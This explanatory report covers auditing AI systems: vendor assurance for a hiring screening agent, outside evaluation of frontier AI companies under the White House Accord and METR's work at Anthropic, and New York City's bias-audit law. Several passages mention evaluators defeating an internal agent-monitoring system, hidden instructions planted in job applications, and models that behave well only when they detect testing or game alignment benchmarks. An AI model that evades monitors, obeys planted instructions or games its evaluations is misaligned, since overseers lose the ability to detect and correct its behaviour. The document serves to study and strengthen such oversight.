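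| Bias test | A measure chosen by the supplier or set by law | The supplier, its lawyers or an outside auditor | The dates of the sampled applications | Age and disability, and the buyer's own settings |

### Model cards and what they leave out

A model card is the developer's description of a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card also covers the safeguards around the model. The card is most useful to a buyer as a list of things to test. If the card lists weaker results in Polish, the employer should try some Polish applications. The employer can't learn from the card how the agent behaves, because the model company tested the model without the vendor's instructions.

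The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best measure of what model companies disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of public disclosure, from the sources of training data to usage policies. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information. They then gave each company a chance to clarify its practices.

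The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI were in a middle group averaging 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power, and about how people use their models and the effects of that use. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. This matters to a buyer because a model may do well on a published test if the questions were in its training data.

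The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop is hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several others stricter, and added companies, including the two lowest scorers. Still, some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, no longer published its computing and energy use.

The Index covers public information, but a customer may get more under a confidentiality agreement. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) says that model companies increasingly share information privately and argues that this makes public disclosure more important. A low score is therefore a reason to ask the vendor what the model company has told it.

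### SOC 2 reports

In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant assesses a supplier's controls against AICPA criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report includes security, and the supplier chooses which of the others to add.

For a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the vendor's controls were suitably designed on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked throughout a period. If the vendor requires two people to approve every software change, the accountant preparing a Type 1 report checks that this rule existed and was sensible. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also checks whether two people approved each of, say, 25 actual changes.

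Neither type normally shows that an AI system makes good decisions. Even processing integrity concerns only whether the system does what the supplier has specified. An accountant might confirm that every application received a score without checking whether the scores made sense.

The AICPA has proposed revising its SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists new points of focus, including AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) and automated decisions. Comments close on 15 January 2027. If approved, the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though suppliers could adopt them earlier. Under the current criteria, points of focus guide the accountant's judgement and suppliers don't have to meet each one, so a report under the new criteria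 might still contain little about AI. The AICPA is separately consulting on how suppliers describe their systems in these reports (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). That could help buyers more if it makes suppliers state where they use AI and whose model it is.

### AIUC-1 and the joint offering

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote the AIUC-1 standard specifically for AI agents. The audit firm Schellman lists the standard's six principles as security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. The auditor collects evidence about the supplier's controls, while AIUC tests the agent with thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. These attempts to make the agent misbehave are the standard's main advantage over SOC 2.

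The supplier chooses its auditor and which agent to certify, so the employer should check that the certificate names the screening agent and the tools it can use. It should also ask which version of the standard was used, since AIUC updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, another of its auditors. The employer also needs the test results, including the failures. The certification announcements are less informative. KPMG was the first Big Four accounting firm with a certified agent, Fieldguide (2026) had the first certified platform for audit and advisory work, and *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a first for financial operations.

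On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. They call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The combination makes sense because SOC 2 covers the company's controls and AIUC-1 adds repeated tests of the agent's behaviour.

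Quarterly retesting is much better than a yearly visit, but the screening agent makes about 13,000 decisions in a quarter. If the vendor replaced the model the day after a test, an untested version could make all of those decisions. The scenarios also can't show whether the agent recognises a good warehouse worker.

Unusually, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and has an insurance business. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) argues that insurance will discipline companies faster than any framework and that "the premium becomes the audit". This is partly right, because whoever pays the claims has a good reason to find faults first, but that reason extends only to losses the policy covers. A rejected applicant who never sues costs the insurer nothing, and if the policy excludes discrimination claims, the insurer has no reason to look for discrimination. AIUC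 also gains customers if suppliers find the certificate reasonably easy to get. The employer should ask whether the vendor has bought the insurance, who pays the claims and what the policy excludes.

### Security and bias tests

In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a system. Suppliers often share only a summary letter, which may give the number of serious faults but not what the testers covered. For the screening agent, the employer should ask whether the testers hid instructions in a job application, whether they tried to make the agent email one applicant's file to another, and whether anyone retested the repairs.

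The scope of a bias test report needs the same scrutiny. Vendors tend to pool applications from many customers, and a pooled impact ratio of 0.9 could hide a ratio of 0.7 at one employer. The data may also omit whole groups. Workday argues in its filings that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data contained no ages. The vendor's own testers may have the same problem.

A vendor may also advertise its bias tests but keep the results secret. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge in the Mobley case ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-test data, according to Maatman and colleagues. The judge found the data privileged because Workday's lawyers had curated them and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had said in a published fact sheet that it tests for bias, but the judge held that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege.

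Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend that companies run bias tests through their lawyers. This is sensible for a defendant but bad for buyers, because a vendor that does so may be able to withhold the results. An employer shouldn't accept a vendor's claim that it tests for bias as evidence until it sees a report, and it should make the vendor agree to produce one for customers. The employer also has to decide whether to keep its own tests privileged. If it does, it generally can't use good results in its defence.

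### Buying the agent again

Suppose the employer reconsiders the screening agent after the July audit as if buying it for the first time. The vendor sends a SOC 2 Type 2 report that covers October to March and has a clean opinion.

The reader should start with the description of the system. It includes the vendor's applicant database but not the agent, so the accountant's opinion doesn't cover the agent. The report also excludes the model company, as SOC 2 rules allow, so the employer will have to ask for that company's own report. In the test results, the accountant reports finding no approval for 3 of 25 sampled software changes. The sample is so small that the true share of unapproved changes could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The accountant judged that the missing approvals didn't undermine the controls as a whole, but unapproved changes have already caused this employer trouble.

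The report also lists what customers must do for the controls to work, such as closing the accounts of people who leave. For the months since March, the vendor offers a "bridge letter" in which it states that nothing important has changed, but no accountant checked the letter.

None of these documents covers the employer's own applicants, so the employer needs an acceptance test, with limits set in advance and a right to withdraw from the purchase if the agent fails. The test should use the exact version and settings on sale, and the vendor should not see the cases beforehand. The February test of 400 qualified applicants was too small to show whether the agent met its 8% limit on wrongful rejections. If the agent kept wrongly rejecting 7%, the employer would have to test nearly 3,000 qualified applicants to be confident that the true rate was below the limit. An agent that wrongly rejected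 4% could pass a test of about 200. The employer may therefore spend less by insisting on a better agent than by proving that a borderline one is good enough.

### Contract terms

The employer will need some evidence only after something goes wrong. Four terms matter most:

| Term | What to ask for | A weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | Reports, staff interviews and a test environment, every year and after any serious incident | "Reasonable cooperation" |
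| Change notice | Thirty days' notice of changes to the model, instructions or scoring, with both versions available for comparison | Notice of changes the vendor considers material |
| Log access | The text received, score, version and settings for every decision, in a form the employer can export, for four years and after the contract ends | A dashboard of totals for the last 90 days |
| Incident notice | Notice within 72 hours of data leaks, wrongful rejections and bias findings, including those at other customers | Notice of confirmed security breaches |

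The May ruling shows why companies shouldn't leave log access vague. The plaintiffs also wanted the applicant data of Workday's customers. The magistrate judge found that Workday had no legal right to obtain those data on demand, but some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. An employer in such a dispute might be unable to get the records it needs to defend itself.

A vendor can't reliably promise thirty days' notice of a model change if the model company can change or withdraw the model with two weeks' notice. The employer should ask to see the notice terms in the vendor's contract with the model company, and ask whether the vendor can keep the agent on a dated version of the model.

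A small employer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. If so, it should focus on requests that cost the vendor little because every customer can benefit, such as a version number on each decision, an export button and an email before each change.

### When the model changes

Suppose the vendor gives notice of a new model. The employer reruns the 400 qualified applicants through both versions. The old version wrongly rejects 28 and the new one 30, so the error rates are nearly the same. But only 12 people are rejected by both. The new version accepts 16 people the old one rejected. It also rejects 18 people the old one accepted, and 11 of those 18 have foreign qualifications.

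Noise would account for about 24 of those 34 changes, because the agent is inconsistent on 6% of identical applications. The 11 changes involving foreign qualifications are more worrying, and the employer should test more applications of that kind before it accepts the vendor's update. It could not have seen this pattern in the release notes, which would probably report that accuracy was unchanged.

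After a minor update, the employer could rerun only the fixed set of job applications it uses to detect drift, since a full retest each time would be wasteful. It could save the full test for a new model or an unexpected result. The agent should stay on the old version until the new one passes. If the vendor has already withdrawn the old version, recruiters should make the decisions in the meantime.

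### Why suppliers limit access

Suppliers have good reasons to refuse some requests. A detailed penetration test report could help attackers, and raw logs may contain data about other customers' applicants. The agent's instructions and scoring method may be most of what the supplier has to sell, and applicants who knew them could tailor their applications to them. Answering each customer separately also takes staff time. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If each one required two days of Workday staff time a year, the company would need about 100 full-time employees just to answer requests. Shared reports such as SOC 2 exist largely to avoid this.

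These reasons don't apply equally to everything a buyer might ask for. An attacker gains nothing from an impact ratio, and a version number isn't much of a trade secret. The employer's decision log covers its own applicants, so privacy is a weak reason to withhold it from the employer. A vendor that cites security when asked for any of these probably has another reason for refusing.

The employer can accept partial access to sensitive material. Its auditor could read the full penetration report in the vendor's office without taking a copy. Several customers could pay for one independent tester, who would see the instructions and internal results but report only conclusions, as some outside evaluators do inside AI laboratories. This protects secrets and spreads the cost, but the customers have to trust the tester and should choose the tester themselves. The employer can also run as many applications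 as it likes in a test environment without seeing the instructions, provided it can confirm that the environment matches the live agent.

If the vendor won't provide a version number, notice of changes or the employer's own log, the employer shouldn't let the agent reject anyone by itself, whatever certificates come with it.

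## What can outsiders verify about the companies that build the models?

The vendor of the screening agent can't vouch for everything the agent does, because it rents the language model from another company. For years, outsiders knew little about the companies that build models beyond what those companies chose to publish. In 2026, six leading AI companies promised to let outsiders examine their safety work, and one of them, Anthropic, gave a team of independent researchers roughly the same access as its own employees.

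These examinations mostly concern dangers such as AI systems escaping human control. They don't cover whether a model treats job applicants fairly, so an employer can't use them in place of its own tests. But they show how much an outsider can learn with far better access than any customer will get, and that little of it may reach the public.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced the Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell AI to many businesses, did not. The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration unveiled it together with an executive order, and the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils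 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

The signatories made four commitments but at first set no dates. They agreed on dates in early December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments, and the table compares them with the three lines that companies use for other risks.

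| Commitment | Deadline | Nearest part of the three lines | What the deadline leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety controls | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | First line | How strict the standards are, since they are the company's own |
| Internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Second line | Whether the team can delay a release |
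| External auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | The testing that internal audit would do, by an outsider | What the auditor examines, and when the work must end |
| Independent board committee to review compliance | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | Audit committee | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

The internal team's place in this scheme depends on whom it reports to. If it reports to the executive who wants to release the next model, that executive can overrule it. A team that reports to the board committee would be closer to internal audit.

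Each company also has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards, so at first the auditor may have no agreed criteria to check against. This may be because audits take time to plan. But a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December for a study of one safeguard.

The original September pledge was even looser. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a promise to work with external "auditors or evaluators", so a company could plausibly say it had kept the pledge after paying for a single test of a single model.

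### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests the most advanced models, access similar to an employee's. The Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (Sizov, 2026) reports that six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

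METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may publicly describe those redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Most internal auditors get worse terms, since their reports seldom leave the company.

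Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, and with the consultancy Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test safeguards, attack models to find weaknesses, and assess alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture therefore may not have the same right to publish as METR.

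An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks at OpenAI trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's internal agents for misbehaviour. They found a number of new vulnerabilities. METR had run a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March and found several there too. METR lists both exercises among its published work. Such tests resemble the penetration tests that suppliers buy, and they give unusually clear evidence because a monitor either catches a hidden action or misses it. They provide less evidence about how often an agent would attempt one.

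METR also examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted, but it could not say this about its next big assessment.

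### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. This matters for safety because a company may lose track of what its models can do if they improve faster than it can test them.

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on its estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The work took about 27 person-weeks, which isn't much for a question of this size.

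METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (METR's 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8).

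The estimate depended heavily on which developers' models METR included. At 1.9 times the old rate, a year brings progress that used to take about 23 months. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4, or about 17 months. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which could explain the gap. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

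Outsiders could not have established this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. The scores of unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, the evaluators changed their minds because of the internal data, which is some evidence that they weren't looking for the answer they found.

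### What the public didn't get to see

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October, perhaps because the work had started two months before that announcement. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

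Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern if faster progress is itself the danger. However, the same redactions would also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers cannot tell the two motives apart. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for the report. He wants Congress to see the full version and endorses another writer's suggestion that it subpoena the company.

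The complaint is a little unfair to METR, because financial auditors don't publish their evidence either. They issue an opinion, sometimes with a few pages on the hardest judgements, and keep their working papers confidential. Investors accept this because auditors hold licences, follow shared standards, and know that inspectors may read those papers later. METR's readers got more detail than investors usually do but have none of these protections. A second evaluator or a government agency could provide the independent inspection by reading the unredacted version, without revealing anything to competitors.

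METR saw the evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version, so the redactions don't weaken METR's grounds for its conclusion, but everybody else has to rely on METR's judgement. Since METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, another competent reader might have reached a different conclusion.

### Where Anthropic's own report fell short

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks its models pose, and METR has reviewed several of them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February report about the risk of catastrophe from models automating research. It published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

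The August report's weakness was its wording. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also had the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that exceeding a factor of two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the same document that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

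The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader who saw only "not yet" could easily have assumed a figure like 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider couldn't have raised this objection without seeing both versions, and a careful auditor looks for this sort of problem in any company's disclosures.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, describes the investigation as her colleagues' work. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

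This part of the work comes closest to what accountants mean by an audit, because METR compared evidence with a threshold that Anthropic had set in advance. But the threshold left room for interpretation, so two parties with much the same data could disagree about whether the company had crossed it.

METR published its review on 5 November, just over sixteen weeks after the date of the models it covered. At twice the old pace, those sixteen weeks would produce roughly as much progress as thirty-two weeks used to. The finding that risks were low is therefore a finding about July.

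### How much assurance does this give?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale for comparing such work. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of leading AI companies. The scale's four AI Assurance Levels measure how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion, so even a high-level audit could reach a damning conclusion about a company.

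A Level 1 audit covers particular systems over a limited time. The auditor gets some non-public information but relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of existing practice and want leading developers in general to start with it.

At Level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. For example, an auditor of a safety team's work would read the records of actual model reviews and interview people who had disagreed with the outcome, instead of accepting a description of how the team reviews a new model. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced companies to reach this level soon.

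They consider Levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At the top of the scale, auditors would verify claims continuously and have enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company. This "treaty grade" assurance would be good enough for governments that don't trust each other. It would need records that the company can't alter, for much the same reason that the employer's auditors compare the screening agent's log with the email server.

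METR's assessment of Anthropic's research probably belongs somewhere between Levels 1 and 2. METR had deep access, including interviews, but it examined only one kind of risk, and Anthropic controlled the systems that held the data. METR acknowledged similar limits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in 2025. It had to assume that many of the company's answers were in good faith, and it warned that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Embedded staff can make lies harder to sustain by checking one employee's account against another's, but a team of six can't monitor a whole company.

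The scale measures how thoroughly the auditor looked, but it can't make a vague claim checkable. Cotra makes this point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), writing for herself and not for METR. She thinks outside groups could do valuable work verifying safety claims, but that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those.

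Much of this work lacks suitable criteria by the accountants' test, so calling it an audit overstates what it offers. METR has had to explain in the past that it did not claim to have audited anything. The work is still worth doing. The argument about 1.97 and 2 began with a number that Anthropic had committed to, and companies could commit to many more, such as the share of hidden harmful actions that a monitor must catch.

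### Who should do the auditing?

The Accord has made this an urgent commercial question, since six rich companies have until the end of December to hire an external auditor. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of the audit firm Schellman says the deal has a "giant loophole" and asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it would gain business if companies had to use accredited auditors. Her question is still a good one, because the December commitment, as Stan lists it, sets no qualifications for the auditor.

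Accounting and certification firms know how to define a scope, sample evidence, document their work and stay independent of a client, but few have studied how a model might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's list of what an evaluator needs begins with expertise in assessing advanced models, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong. Technical evaluators such as METR have that expertise, but no professional body licenses them or inspects their files.

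Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, so she too has an interest in the matter. A second team can't repeat an assessment whose main data are secret, but it can repeat an attack on a monitoring system if the company keeps the version that the first team tested.

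A mixed team is probably the most practical approach, with technical evaluators testing the models and auditors checking the records, the sampling and the independence of the exercise. AIUC and the AICPA are already trying a similar division of labour for business agents.

#### Payment and conflicts of interest

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

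Being paid by the company it audits does not in itself disqualify an auditor, since every listed company pays the firm that audits its accounts. The usual safeguards are that the audit committee chooses the firm, regulators inspect its work, and the law limits what else it may sell to the client. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. In response to Enron's collapse, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to listed companies they audit.

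No such rule covers AI evaluation. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, and in December 2025 it and Anthropic formed a joint group to help large companies adopt Claude. Accenture could therefore lose sales as well as a client if it published a harsh finding about Claude. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve its evaluations. That may well be true, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. An independent board committee could reduce the conflict by choosing the evaluator itself and receiving the full report before management edits it.

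METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it examines. Its donors could also affect its independence, because they might hold shares in AI companies or have strong views about them. METR's readers should be able to find out who those donors are.

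#### Is METR independent enough?

An evaluator's independence depends on more than money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest if its staff had to meet the legal standard for accountants, who would generally have a conflict if they had lived with or dated the people they audit.

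METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and its later reviews partly answer the criticism Gyges made in September. In November, METR publicly told Anthropic that the company might have crossed its own threshold and that the company's wording had been less informative than it could have been. Friendly evaluators can still be too gentle in ways that nobody sees, for example by not asking a question that would embarrass someone they know. But a strict ban on social ties might exclude many of the people who understand these models, because the field is small and they have worked together for years. METR could instead keep staff with close ties off the relevant review and say in each report that it has done so.

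The objection about staff is harder to answer. METR's review of the August report covered one section, on automated research, and its review two weeks earlier covered another, on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Even a well-funded non-profit would struggle to do such reviews for six companies several times a year. The planned spending by Anthropic and Accenture would add a lot of capacity, but from an evaluator with more conflicts of interest.

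Gyges is also right about authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. A bank can't dismiss those examiners when it dislikes their findings, but Anthropic can end METR's access. Doing so would bring bad publicity, but Anthropic might accept that when access mattered most. A fixed term would help, as would a rule that METR may publish the reasons if its access ends early.

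### Could such audits become compulsory?

The White House has considered giving the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until that happens, a signatory that misses the December deadline breaks no law unless it misleads its investors about what it has done.

An early version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on leading AI developers, would have required the largest ones to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement before the governor signed the bill. The law instead requires those companies to publish their safety frameworks and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, and a company that used none can comply by saying so.

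Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model. The company couldn't withdraw these experts' access, as it can with METR. The EU's code of practice for such models also calls for companies to bring in qualified outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

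That exception suggests the first problems a compulsory audit would face. If the Accord became law as it stands, six companies would have to hire auditors from a field with few qualified people, and each auditor would check its client against standards the client had written. A law could fix the second problem fairly quickly by letting someone else set the minimum standards, but training enough auditors would take years.

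## Have AI audits changed how companies behave?

Some audits have changed how companies behave, but the first law to require them for commercial hiring tools has had little demonstrable effect. Outside researchers have embarrassed companies into repairing AI products by publishing test results. The law, New York City's Local Law 144, has since July 2023 required bias audits of software that helps decide whom to hire or promote. More than three years later, nobody knows how many employers should have had an audit or whether hiring has become fairer.

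### What New York City requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notices. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

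If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, but the employer may use a different cutoff. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants could publish nearly equal figures for men and women even if most of the people it interviews are men.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could lawfully publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help an applicant who sues under other discrimination laws. The fine for breaking the law is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

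Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. The screening agent rejects people by itself, so the law would cover it. If recruiters instead made every decision, giving the agent's score 30% of the weight and work experience 35%, the employer could conclude that it needed no audit, even though the model and any bias in it had not changed.

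### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, about as long as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked the results and counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

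The other employers have not necessarily broken the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, sent their notices by email, or kept an audit private. An outsider can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the results may differ for warehouse or shop work.

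Employers also have a reason to withhold audits, because a published one can become evidence in a discrimination case. The maximum fine for one continuous violation is $547,500 a year. If an employer thought it had a 5% chance of paying that, withholding the audit would cost it about $27,000 a year on average, far less than a serious lawsuit. *Null Compliance* cites interviews in which several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

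Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors said in interviews that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Selective publication would explain the difference, with employers releasing good results and withholding bad ones, but the researchers had no way to prove this.

### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so employers do publish some unfavourable results. The figure is less of a contradiction than it seems, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, and one below 0.8 is enough for it to count. Some groups are also small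 enough that chance alone will produce a few low ratios.

The data behind the ratios were often poor. Most reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used test data, which the law allows when an employer has too few records. In some of these audits, a computer had generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores contain no information about the tool, so such an audit would tend to find no bias even in software that rejected every woman.

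In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the impact ratios. If a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 225 of 500 women, the rates are 50% and 45%, and the impact ratio is a healthy 0.9. But if another 100 applicants didn't state their sex, and all of them were women the tool rejected, the rate for women would be 225 out of 600, or 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75.

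In that worst case, 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants belonged to each group in the same proportions as everyone else. The true figure is probably even lower, since a tool is unlikely to reject everyone who leaves a box empty. But a reader can't treat a published ratio of 0.85 as a pass without knowing how many applicants it omits.

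The law also lets an auditor pool data from several employers and from different kinds of job, which can hide bias just as it can in a vendor's own tests. Suppose a tool sees 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each of two jobs:

| Job | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Call centre | 28 | 40 | 0.70 |
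| Both | 88 of 200 (44%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.98 |

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined one vendor's screening decisions for many employers, analysing each position separately. It found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions, and about 26% of Black applicants' applications went to tools with such an impact. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that the study covered 4 million applications for 1,700 positions. Roughly 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have gone forward if the software had advanced them at the rate of the most favoured group. US employment law applies to each position separately, so an employer could pass an audit that pools positions and still lose a discrimination case over one job.

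### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

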